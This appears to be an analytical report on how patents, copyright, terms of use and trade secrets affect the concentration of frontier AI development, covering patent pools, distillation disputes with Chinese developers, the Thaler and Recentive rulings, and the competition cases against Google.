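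A firm without patents can still get a licence, but it has to pay cash, while an established firm can often trade its own patents. Even a good patent may not help a firm much against a company that controls something else the firm needs. In the 1990s, Intergraph, which built workstations around Intel's chips, accused Intel of infringing its patents. Intel sued back and cut Intergraph off from confidential technical information it needed to design its computers. The Federal Trade Commission challenged this policy, known as "IP for IP", and settled with Intel. In Intergraph's own suit, an appeals court found no antitrust violation because the two companies did not compete in microprocessors. Shapiro acknowledges the worry that such arrangements make it harder for upstarts to challenge market leaders.

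In a patent pool, several owners license their patents as one package, usually to anyone who pays. The pool for MPEG-2, a standard for compressing video, combined the patents of nine owners, and an independent expert checked that each patent was essential. A pool lowers the total price if buyers need every patent, but it ends competition between the patents if they are alternatives. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission challenged a pool on that ground. Its members, two makers of eye-surgery lasers, shared the proceeds each time a surgeon used one of their machines. They replied that neither could make its lasers without infringing the other's patents, but they dissolved the pool.

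### The sewing machine pool

The first patent pool in the United States, formed by the sewing machine industry, shows how a pool can lower prices and still hurt outsiders. In the 1850s no company could build a good machine without infringing someone else's patent, and patent owners sued each other constantly. In 1856 Elias Howe, who had patented an early machine, and the manufacturers Singer, Wheeler & Wilson, and Grover & Baker combined their patents in a pool that lasted until 1877.

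The pool reduced the licence fees for nine patents needed to build a state-of-the-art machine, as the theory of royalty stacking predicts. But outsiders paid higher fees than members and were more likely to be sued, so an outsider who improved the machine would earn less from the improvement than a member would.

The sewing machine pool's patents covered the lockstitch, which is stronger than its main alternative, the chain stitch, and less likely to unravel (Merges 2015). After 1856, patents on lockstitch technology dropped sharply, and inventors put more effort into the chain stitch. In *Patent Pools and the Direction of Innovation*, the economic historians Ryan Lampe and Petra Moser tracked innovations by new firms and found that the pool seemed to discourage work on the technology it covered and shift research elsewhere. Their earlier work also found that sewing machine speeds improved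 more slowly while the pool existed, and that progress resumed after it dissolved.

The Civil War disrupted many industries midway through the pool's life, so it may have contributed to the slowdown. But it does not explain why inventors moved from the better stitch to the worse one, which makes that shift the most convincing part of the evidence.

Lampe and Moser later studied patent pools in 20 industries during the 1930s. Written Description's *Lampe & Moser on Patent Pools* (2012) reports that patent applications in the pooled technologies fell about 16% after a pool formed, though the average patent was of higher quality. The post raises the question of whether pools caused the decline. Owners may form a pool when a technology is mature and the easy inventions are gone, in which case patenting would fall anyway.

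### Who owns the AI patents?

Patent offices granted 131,121 AI patents in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited in China Services Info's *Report affirms China's AI rise*. China accounted for 74.2% of them. The United States accounted for 12.1%, down from 42.8% in 2015. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that American patents have more impact and that South Korea has the most AI patents per person.

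A patent applies only in the country or region that grants it, and most Chinese applicants seek protection only at home, so China's share is a poor guide to what developers elsewhere may do. An American developer faces more risk from the roughly 16,000 patents a year in the US share and from foreign companies' patents granted in the United States.

The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, counted about 54,000 generative AI inventions in patent filings published from 2014 to 2023. Tencent, the insurer Ping An and Baidu owned the most. IBM came fifth, Google's parent company eighth and Microsoft tenth. In the United States, AI patenting is largely concentrated among IBM, Microsoft and Google, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes charts.

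OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models now score highest in public tests, were not among the ten largest patent owners in the UN agency's count. If the large owners started to trade patents the way chip makers do, the two companies would be more like newcomers than incumbents, but unlike most newcomers, they could pay in cash.

### The transformer patent

Almost every leading language model uses the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in June 2017. Google applied for a patent before publishing the design, and the US patent office granted it in 2019. Its main claim covers a version with two parts, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Most chatbots use only a decoder, but Google obtained a separate patent on a decoder-only version in 2023.

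Rivals have openly built on the transformer for years, and Google is not known to have sued any of them over it. Google also released transformer code under the Apache licence, an open-source licence that gives users the right to any of the contributor's patents that the code needs. A user who sues over the code loses that right, and the licence may not protect a company that wrote its own version.

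Google has several plausible reasons not to sue. Microsoft could countersue with its own patents, a court might strike Google's patents down, and a suit against smaller AI companies would attract antitrust attention. None of these reasons is permanent, and Google could still sue later. US law lets a patent owner collect damages for the six years before it sues, and staying silent for longer does not by itself forfeit them.

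Some developers have promised to limit how they use their patents. OpenAI said in 2024 that it would use its patents only defensively, as long as the other party does not sue OpenAI, help others to sue it, or harm OpenAI or its users. The last condition is vague enough to cover many kinds of conduct. Such a promise is also less secure than a licence, because a court might not enforce it against a company that later buys the patents. The LOT Network, which Google and others founded in 2014, deals with that risk more directly. When a patent troll acquires a member's patent, the other members automatically receive a licence.

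### Would a court uphold them?

Many AI patents may be invalid. US courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, and since the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank* they have struck down many software patents that described a familiar activity carried out on a computer.

In April 2025 the Federal Circuit applied this rule to machine learning in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*. Recentive had patented the use of machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes television stations should show in which cities. The court held that applying ordinary machine learning to a new field does not make a method eligible for a patent, even if it does the job faster than people did. Retraining the model as new data arrives did not make Recentive's methods eligible either, since that is how machine learning normally works.

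*Recentive* is a bigger problem for companies that apply AI than for those that develop frontier models. The court left room for patents on improvements to machine learning itself, and a new network design or a cheaper training method could well qualify. The ruling weakens the patents most likely to trouble a start-up that uses AI in medicine or logistics, but it also weakens the patents that the start-up might show to investors.

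Five months later, the patent office moved in the other direction. Its appeal judges had rejected a Google DeepMind application, which described a way to train a model on a new task without losing what it had learned from earlier ones, as an abstract idea. In *Ex parte Desjardins*, a panel that included the new director, John Squires, overturned that rejection in September 2025 and warned against excluding AI inventions as a category. The application still faced a rejection for obviousness. The office later made the decision binding on its examiners and judges.

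*Desjardins* doesn't bind the courts, which can still strike down patents the patent office grants, so there will likely be more AI patents of uncertain validity. That hurts small firms more than large ones, because proving a patent invalid in court usually costs millions of dollars. Since 2025, the office has also made it harder to challenge a patent before its own judges, which used to be the cheaper route.

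### Patents nobody can see being used

A patent owner who cannot tell that a rival is using its invention has little basis for a suit. Companies train models on their own machines, and outsiders can seldom tell from the finished model which method produced it. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset size or training duration for several of their largest systems. Infringement by an open-weight developer is easier to detect because anyone can inspect its network design, so patents may threaten the developers that share the most.

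Patents on training methods are also limited by location, so a US patent does not cover training in Japan. Importing a product made by a patented process does infringe under US law, but the Federal Circuit held in 2003 that this rule covers physical goods, not information. Model weights look more like information. A US patent on a system for running the model would still apply to anyone who uses that system in the United States.

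These weaknesses make secrecy more attractive. A patent application has to explain the invention to rivals, who may then use it without the owner being able to tell. But if a company keeps an idea secret, someone else may patent it later. US law protects the company if it was already using the idea commercially at least a year before the other party applied. Publishing a paper prevents later applicants from patenting what it describes. The AI industry's habit of publishing, which has weakened in recent years, has probably kept many basic methods free to use.

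### Who has actually sued?

The best-known patent suits over AI mostly concern hardware.

| Patent owner | Defendant | Filed | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular Computing | Google | 2019, settled in 2024 | Chips that calculate quickly with low precision |
| FriendliAI | Hugging Face | 2023 | Software that groups users' requests to a language model |
| ParTec | Microsoft, then Nvidia | 2024 | Design of AI supercomputers |
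| Xockets | Nvidia and Microsoft | 2024 | Processors that move data around a data centre |
| Netlist | Samsung, Google and Super Micro | 2025 | Memory for servers and AI chips |
| Adeia | AMD | 2025 | Ways of joining and making chips |

Singular had sought up to $1.67 billion from Google, about two days of Google's revenue at the time. The companies did not disclose the terms of their settlement. Almost all of the defendants are rich, which fits what Cohen and colleagues found, although well-known suits would tend to involve well-known companies anyway. FriendliAI's case, the only one about software for running language models, was between start-ups.

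Hardware patents are easier to enforce. A court is less likely to call a physical device an abstract idea, and an engineer can often take a chip apart to see how it works. A patent owner can also complain to the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can block infringing imports, as Netlist did. The eBay ruling doesn't limit the commission, though the commission has to consider the public interest and the president can overrule it. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so an order against a leading chip would slow frontier AI more than almost any other patent remedy. For the same reason, the government would probably not leave such an order in place for long.

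### A dormant thicket, and what could wake it

A thicket keeps firms out only if owners can enforce their patents and choose to do so.

| Condition | Frontier models | AI chips and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Many patents with many owners | Yes | Yes |
| Patents likely to survive in court | Uncertain | More likely |
| Owners can detect use | Rarely for training, more often for open-weight models | Often |
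| Owners sue or charge rivals | Seldom so far | Regularly |

Companies actively enforce the many overlapping patents on chips, and large companies have decades of experience in cross-licensing them. Overlapping patents also cover AI models, but their owners rarely enforce them. These patents might discourage a few investors, but there is no good evidence that they have kept a developer from the frontier. The cost of computing is a much more obvious obstacle.

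A large patent owner that falls behind might be the first to change this. A company whose products have failed has less to lose from a countersuit than one that sells a leading model. IBM owns many AI patents and does not compete for the best model, so it would risk less by suing than Google would. One big verdict could then persuade other companies to build up patents and demand royalties, as Polaroid's did.

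Failed start-ups could also lead to more patent lawsuits. Cohen and colleagues found that patent trolls had bought about 69% of their patents from someone else. If investors lose patience with AI, bankrupt companies will sell their patents to the highest bidder. Anthropic now fits the profile of the companies trolls prefer to sue, because it listed its shares in November 2026, already faces many other lawsuits and, according to Mowshowitz, had $131 billion on hand that October.

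Congress could also revive weak patents. Senators reintroduced a bill in 2025 that would remove most of the restrictions on patenting software, which would make rulings like *Recentive* much rarer.

If owners began enforcing their AI patents, Google and Microsoft could trade patents, while OpenAI and Anthropic could buy licences or buy patents to trade. A new developer would have to pay for licences with its investors' money, as the chip manufacturers of the 1990s did. Patents would then do more to concentrate frontier AI than to slow it, unless an owner won a court order blocking the use of a chip or method that every developer needs.

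## Can AI developers use licences and terms of use to hold back rivals?

Licences and terms of use mostly hold back rivals that follow them voluntarily. Large AI developers forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train competing models, but US law gives that ban weak support, and developers have hardly tried to enforce it in court. Closing accounts and making products harder to copy seem to work better.

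### What the terms forbid

Developers worry about distillation because a good model's answers can be used to train another model. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes an early example. Stanford researchers started with the weights of Meta's Llama and trained it on answers from an OpenAI model, producing a small model called Alpaca whose output was similar to the OpenAI model's.

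OpenAI's *Business terms* prohibit customers from using output to "develop any artificial intelligence models that compete with our products and services". The company makes exceptions, such as for models that only sort or classify data and that the customer keeps to itself. Google's terms for Gemini contained much the same ban in 2024. Anthropic's consumer terms that year went further and ruled out any product that would "supplant or compete with our Services". Some of these terms can also apply to outside researchers who test models.

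Developers of open-weight models choose from a wider range of conditions.

| Restriction | Example | Legal right behind it | Whom it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training competitors | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for models they run themselves | Contract | Developers that have an account |
| Size limit | Llama: a company with over 700 million monthly users needs Meta's permission | Contract, and copyright if weights qualify | A handful of very large companies |
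| Field limit | Cohere's Aya Expanse: no commercial use | Contract, and copyright if weights qualify | Companies of any size |
| Credit | Llama 3.1: a model built on it must have "Llama" at the start of its name | Contract, and copyright if weights qualify | Almost nobody |
| None to speak of | DeepSeek's R1 (MIT licence) and OpenAI's gpt-oss (Apache licence) | Little needed | Nobody |

Meta's size limit works against concentration, if anything. It is based on how many users a company had in the month before Meta released each version, so a start-up can adopt Llama freely and keep using that version however large it grows, while a company the size of Google has to ask Meta for permission. Meta used to forbid using Llama's output to improve other language models, but it dropped that rule with Llama 3.1 in 2024.

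### Who owns the output?

Copyright would be the best basis for these restrictions because it applies to everyone, not just people who accepted the terms. In the main US case on machine-made work, the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had tried to register copyright in a picture, listing his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author.

The court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal because the Copyright Act requires a human author. The judges pointed to provisions that make little sense for a machine: copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, an author's widow and children can inherit some rights, and transferring a copyright takes a signature. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

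The court did not decide whether building and using the machine made Thaler himself the author, because he had given up that argument earlier. A person who edits a model's answer heavily, or writes a very creative prompt, may therefore own part of the result. But that person would normally be the customer, and developers' terms usually assign any rights in the output to the customer anyway. Oddly, OpenAI gives its customers whatever rights exist in an answer while restricting what they may do with it.

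### Who owns the weights?

It is less clear whether weights qualify for copyright. *Thaler* does not settle this, because a developer would name its engineers, not a machine, as the authors. Henderson and Lemley think a copyright claim would probably fail anyway. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but software sets the billions of individual numbers, so the engineers' contribution resembles a customer's prompt. The Copyright Act also excludes processes and methods of operation, and weights are largely instructions for turning an input into an output.

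A developer could reply that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, even though no person writes it either. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote. A developer might instead claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data. But developers rarely own that data, and collecting whatever is available online takes little creativity. The claim would also be awkward for a company that argues in other cases that its models do not contain copies of authors' books.

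These arguments are convincing for ordinary pretraining, although US courts have not yet tested them properly. British law could favour developers more, because since 1988 it has treated the person who arranges for a computer to generate a work as the work's author.

Meta's experience suggests that a developer has little control once its weights are public. In 2023 it sent copyright notices to websites that hosted unofficial copies of Llama. It gave up after the copies spread and some recipients contested the notices.

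Developers normally enforce an open-weight licence by threatening to withdraw permission to copy the model. If nobody needs permission, the threat has no effect. Meta can still rely on contract law against people who clicked "agree" on its official download page, but not against someone who got the same file elsewhere.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

State law governs contracts, and the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Courts disagree about whether those include rights under a contract.

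In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a customer bought telephone listings on a disc and resold them online, although the licence in the box allowed only noncommercial use. Copyright does not protect bare listings, but the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, enforced the licence because a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who made it. Several other appeals courts follow this approach, which would probably favour OpenAI.

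The Second Circuit in New York took the opposite view in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of breaching its terms by copying the transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics. The court held that the contract claim was in substance a copyright claim and rejected it, but its order does not bind later panels. Henderson and Lemley consider distillation almost the same, since a developer would be using its terms to control copying of text it does not own.

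Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, gave a broader reason in 2024. The social network X had sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts in breach of its terms. Alsup held that X was trying to set up "its own private copyright system". X's users, not X, owned the posts, its terms left no room for fair use, and X wanted to restrict material, such as user names, that Congress had left free to use. All three points apply at least as well to a ban on distillation.

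But the same courts sometimes enforce terms of use. In 2022 another San Francisco judge ruled that hiQ, a data company, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping its profiles and having contractors use fake accounts. A developer suing over distillation would rely heavily on that decision. Henderson and Lemley's prediction that such terms are probably unenforceable against competitors is sensible, but the law is not settled.

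A competitor could also argue that the ban is anticompetitive. In 1990 an appeals court refused to let a software company enforce its copyright because its licence barred customers from developing competing software for 99 years. Courts generally let a company refuse to serve a rival, but they scrutinise a company more closely if it serves only customers who promise not to compete. Closing a rival's account is therefore much safer for OpenAI than suing the rival.

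Even an enforceable contract would not fully protect an AI developer from rivals. Customers can usually post a model's answers online, and another developer that trains on those answers has not agreed to the contract. The original developer would also find it difficult to prove how much money it lost.

### Free use of other people's work

Developers argue that they may train on books and websites without permission, yet they forbid others to train on their models' output. Henderson and Lemley call this an "uncomfortable asymmetry". Longpre and colleagues found that websites' terms restrict nearly 45% of the text in a widely used training dataset.

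Developers have a practical reason not to sue over breaches of their terms of use. If OpenAI won damages from a company that broke its terms by distilling its models (training on their outputs), every website with similar terms could cite the ruling against OpenAI. If OpenAI lost, distillers would be safer. Henderson and Lemley suspect that YouTube has not sued over the scraping of its videos for similar reasons, because its owner, Google, also scrapes other people's sites. Lemley has represented Anthropic, but it is hard to say which way that would bias him. If courts overrode such terms, Anthropic would be better protected against claims from websites but less protected against distillers.

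Developers reasonably reply that training on a novel produces something quite unlike a novel, whereas distilling a chatbot produces another chatbot. The courts made a similar distinction in the Ross case, where the start-up was building a substitute for Westlaw. But Thomson Reuters owned the copyright in Westlaw's headnotes, and nobody seems to own most of what a chatbot writes. News publishers also say that chatbots replace their articles.

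Developers add that distillers accepted their terms and in some cases lied to get access. The lying matters because trade secret law lets a rival work out how a product functions, but not obtain secrets by misrepresentation. In 2020 an appeals court in Atlanta held that using software to copy huge numbers of insurance quotes could be trade secret theft, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer could argue that millions of answers obtained through false accounts reveal something no ordinary customer would see. This is probably a better claim than breach of contract, but it would not help against a rival that found the answers online.

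### The accusations against Chinese developers

The dispute became prominent in January 2025, when OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude over 16 million prompts, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times. Four months later Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses, according to *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

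Three things happened in September 2026:

- On 8 September the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).
- China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models, as Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported ten days later.
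- OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation on a wide scale (Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Most of the evidence comes from the accusers, who compete with the companies they accuse. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". He is right that distillation is common, but companies mostly use it on their own models, and his point does not address the accusation about fraudulent accounts.

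It is also unclear how much distillation matters. EconoTimes notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured its role in China's AI sector as a whole. Even at 1,000 tokens an answer, sixteen million prompts would yield only 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 15 trillion used to train Apertus. Such answers could still be far more useful per token than web pages, because developers use them late in training to teach a model how to solve problems.

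### What followed

The accusations have led to lobbying, closed accounts and new safeguards, but to no prominent lawsuit over distillation itself. A US judgment would also be hard to collect in China. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation. It describes a mixture of technical defences, bans on government purchases of Chinese models and support for American open-weight ones.

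The Commerce Department did act on chips, with a rule that tightens control over sales to data centres run by third parties in other countries, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule limits Chinese companies' access to computing but does not regulate distillation. A developer that can learn from a rival's answers needs less computing of its own, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported that wider use of distillation could undercut the limits on chips.

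The best evidence that any of these restrictions has slowed a rival is The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, a Chinese developer, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. One person familiar with the matter said the model was delayed partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's flagship model has also stalled.

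This evidence is thin, since it rests on anonymous sources and large models are often late for other reasons. Z.AI also released a smaller model that week and said that it matched models several times its size. But if the account is right, the safeguards slowed Z.AI when OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms had not. Z.AI could have read those terms before November 2026, and the reported delay came from losing access to their models' answers.

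ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is an exception. According to Stan (2026), *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. If the report is accurate, obeying a ban on distillation slows a developer down, and most of the advantage goes to competitors that ignore the ban.

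### Suing over departing staff

Trade secret law protects developers more firmly than their terms of use do, but it has not stopped rivals from hiring their staff. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had intended to join OpenAI. The following month it sued OpenAI, alleging that former xAI employees had taken confidential information, including source code.

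Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secrets case against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI refile. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote (Reuters, *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now*, 2026). The complaint was mostly about eight people who had left xAI for OpenAI around the same time (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026).

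Lin dismissed the amended complaint in June, this time for good. She held that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

The dismissal did not end the separate case against Li, who also faces a criminal investigation and denies wrongdoing, as Konduparty (2026) reports. The lawyer Sarah Tishler explains in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit* that if he refuses to answer questions in the civil case, xAI can ask the court to draw conclusions from his silence, and if he answers, prosecutors can use what he says.

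The law is much more effective when there is proof that someone took files. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI computing systems for the benefit of Chinese companies.

Engineers who take only their experience when they leave are fairly safe legally, especially in California, which does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Their moves help to spread training methods that developers otherwise keep secret, which works against concentration. But frontier developers pay their researchers so much that most of this knowledge probably moves between rich companies.

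### Do open-weight rivals show that the restrictions fail?

Several of the companies accused of distillation publish strong open-weight models, which have stayed within months of the best closed ones, so terms of use have clearly not kept them out. The terms may still affect other developers, because a Chinese developer beyond the practical reach of US courts is the least likely to obey them.

By contrast, an American start-up has assets that a court can reach, investors whose lawyers check where its training data came from, and often a product that depends on an account with OpenAI or Anthropic. Losing that account could hurt it more than a lawsuit would. The ban therefore probably constrains small developers in the United States and allied countries most. There seems to be no study of how many have changed their plans because of it.

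These start-ups can legally train on the answers of some open-weight models instead. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation, and OpenAI's Apache licence for gpt-oss also lets people train on that model's answers. Those answers are somewhat weaker than the ones a rival gets by secretly distilling the best closed model, but the difference is small as long as open-weight models stay close to the frontier.

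How long that lasts depends partly on the safeguards. If the safeguards and the chip rule slow Z.AI, Moonshot and DeepSeek, there will be fewer good models that anyone may legally learn from. Start-ups that never broke anyone's terms would then fall further behind too.

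## How much do intellectual property rights add to the concentration of power in AI?

Intellectual property rights have probably added little to the concentration of AI so far, because computing costs so much more than content. They help some companies more than others, though. Google can train on YouTube videos that YouTube's terms forbid rivals to use, and that advantage would grow if courts required everyone else to buy licences. There is much less evidence on whether the rights give companies more power over society and government than on whether they give them a larger share of the market.

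### Payments for content beside spending on computing

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of up to about $740 billion. The data licences with published totals cost at most about $360 million a year, even if every first payment recurs annually. That is about 0.05% of the four companies' planned capital spending, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is about 0.2%.

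| Comparison | Payments for content | Spending on computing and other capital | Payments as a share of that spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known licences, against the four capital budgets for 2026 | $360 million a year | $740 billion | 0.05% |
| Anthropic's settlement, against the future commitments in its November 2026 filing | $1.5 billion | About $895 billion | 0.2% |
| Licences from News Corp, Reddit and the New York Times, for an entrant that spends $500 million on a leading system | $130 million a year | $500 million | 26% |

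The comparison for the largest companies is rough. Many licences are secret, the capital budgets include things like warehouses, and some of the licence payments come from OpenAI and Apple, whose spending is not in the $740 billion. Anthropic's commitments, which Fortune described as mostly for computing and infrastructure, fall due in future years. Even if licences cost ten times as much and only a tenth of the capital budgets went on AI, the payments would still be only about 5% of that AI spending.

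If the largest companies stopped paying for content, they could buy hardly any more computing with the savings. This is good evidence that the payments have not slowed them much. It is weaker evidence about what copyright could cost, since licences are cheap partly because developers think they can train without them. A ruling that training requires permission would raise the price.

The ratio also shows little about entrants, for whom the same licences might add a quarter to the cost of a first model. But probably few companies at the frontier can raise money for computing and not for content, since investors willing to put up $10 billion for chips would hardly refuse another $130 million. Such companies may be more common among young firms that could reach the frontier later.

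### When a small cost decides who enters

The price of an input doesn't matter if its owner won't license it. Thomson Reuters, for example, refused to license Westlaw to Ross. A developer of general models can usually do without one publisher's text, but video is harder to replace because so much of it is on one site.

An exclusive licence shuts out everyone except the buyer, and an established firm will often outbid a newcomer for one. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained why in 1982, using patents. Suppose the leading company earns $1 billion a year. If a newcomer buys the exclusive licence to an important archive, the newcomer will earn $300 million a year and the leader's profit will fall to $600 million. The newcomer would pay up to $300 million a year for the licence, but the leader would pay up to $400 million to keep it from the newcomer. The leader can bid more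 because competition reduces the two companies' total profit. This has not happened much in AI, because most known data deals leave the seller free to sell to others. A leader could also use non-exclusive licences to raise its rivals' costs, as in the theory of anticompetitive acquiescence.

Legal risk can keep a company out of the market even if nobody sues it. Suppose investors think a start-up would be worth $10 billion if it succeeded, but would then owe $1.5 billion over its training data. That would cut their return by 15%, which would seldom deter them. A possible bill of $72 billion, the maximum in Anthropic's case, could deter them, and so could a risk that nobody can estimate.

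Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks small AI companies cannot afford this legal risk, or afford to protect their users from it as Microsoft and Google do. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026), she describes start-ups such as TollBit and ProRata that let many publishers sell to many AI companies. These marketplaces could help small developers, which have no staff to negotiate hundreds of deals. But Microsoft has opened its own marketplace, where it can also buy, and Radsch warns that large technology companies could buy up the start-ups or scare off their investors. She does not say how many developers the legal risk has kept out.

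### What a platform owner has already

Google can train AI models on its users' own material, an advantage that a new developer can't easily buy. According to the European Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, people who upload videos to YouTube must let Google train AI models on them without payment. YouTube's policies bar rival developers from training on those videos.

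This advantage comes more from contracts than from copyright, since uploaders generally own their videos. A rival that scraped the videos would breach YouTube's terms, which US courts might not enforce. But if courts decided that training requires a licence, Google would already have one from every uploader, while a rival would have to find and pay millions of people. Meta would benefit similarly from posts on Facebook and Instagram. A strict copyright rule could therefore make the platforms' data more valuable at no cost to them.

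Google's other advantage is the traffic it sends to websites, which makes publishers more reluctant to block Google than to block a start-up. Radsch says Google used to send a site about one visitor for every two pages it copied, and now sends one for every 13 to 16. Anthropic copies as many as 73,000 pages for each visitor it sends.

*Groundhog Day for Publishers*, from the US think tank International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), reviews research that also suggests Google's power comes from its search engine. The economists Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman found no clear loss of traffic to news sites after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, but they found a decline after Google introduced AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, in 2024. Another study found that AI Overviews cut daily visits to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. Other changes could explain the timing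 in the news study, but both results fit the idea that a search engine can draw readers away from other sites in a way that a separate chatbot could not, at least at first.

Google also keeps records of what people search for and which results they click. Trade secret law lets it withhold them, and a newcomer can't recreate them from the public web. These records may help Google's search products more than any licence it has bought. Nobody seems to have measured how much they, or YouTube videos, improve a frontier model.

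### The competition cases against Google

Publishers and regulators have challenged Google's position in several countries, but so far no authority has found that Google's access to content has disadvantaged a rival AI developer.

| Place | Subject | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| EU, antitrust | Use of publishers' articles and YouTube videos for AI | Investigation open since December 2025 |
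| EU, Digital Markets Act | Rivals' access to Google's search data and to Android phones | Commission issued orders in July 2026; Google is contesting the data orders in court |
| UK | Publishers' control over AI uses of their content | Regulator ordered an opt-out in June 2026 |
| France | Payment for AI Overviews | Press association asked the competition authority to act in August 2026 |
| Brazil | Use of news content, including in AI Overviews | Regulator reopened its investigation in 2026 |
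| US, suits by publishers | AI answers that reduce publishers' traffic | Judge dismissed them in March and September 2026 |
| US, government's search case | Google's search monopoly | Judge ordered some data sharing; both sides have appealed |

The EU antitrust case against Google bears most directly on concentration, because the Commission is examining harm to rival developers as well as to publishers. Five French publishing groups added a complaint on 29 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*), but they released no traffic figures. If Google loses, it could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

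Since June 2026, Google has let publishers opt out of its AI search features without affecting their ordinary ranking. It announced the opt-out on the day the UK regulator ordered it to offer one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* that the Commission asked publishers over the summer whether they would use it. She notes that a publisher that opts out may disappear from the part of the page that people see first, so the opt-out gives publishers some control, but perhaps not enough for many of them to use it.

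In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta has ruled against publishers twice, although he found in 2024 that Google illegally monopolised search. In the first of the publisher cases, he rejected two small newspaper publishers' claim that Google had unlawfully tied one product to another, because he did not consider Search and AI Overviews separate products, according to Press Gazette. On 30 September 2026 he dismissed suits by the education company Chegg and by Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone. PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026) reports his view that antitrust law cannot replace legislation on the economic effects of new technology.

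ICLE argues that regulators are protecting the wrong people. In its view, whether AI companies must pay publishers is a question for copyright law, and competition law should address whether AI Overviews keeps users away from rival AI services. This division makes sense if the concern is concentration. A payment from Google to publishers would not help a new developer, and could hurt it if courts took the payment as evidence of a licensing market. Google has already started a pilot that pays about 100 publishers.

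Making Google share its data would help rivals more directly. The EU's order gives competing search engines and AI chatbots daily records for five years at prices based on cost, according to Rijo (2026), *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*. The ABA Journal reports that Mehta also ordered Google to share some search data with certain rivals. The appeals court could still change his order. The Justice Department and Google asked it to hear their appeals as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

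### Evidence that rivals can keep up

In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, Alden Abbott and Satya Marar of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argue that the worry about data is overblown. They see data as a cost like any other, and one that investors have been willing to pay. By March 2024, Anthropic had raised $5 billion, Mistral $553 million and Cohere $435 million. By November 2024, 17 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4. OpenAI led the chatbot market even though Google and Meta had far more data about users.

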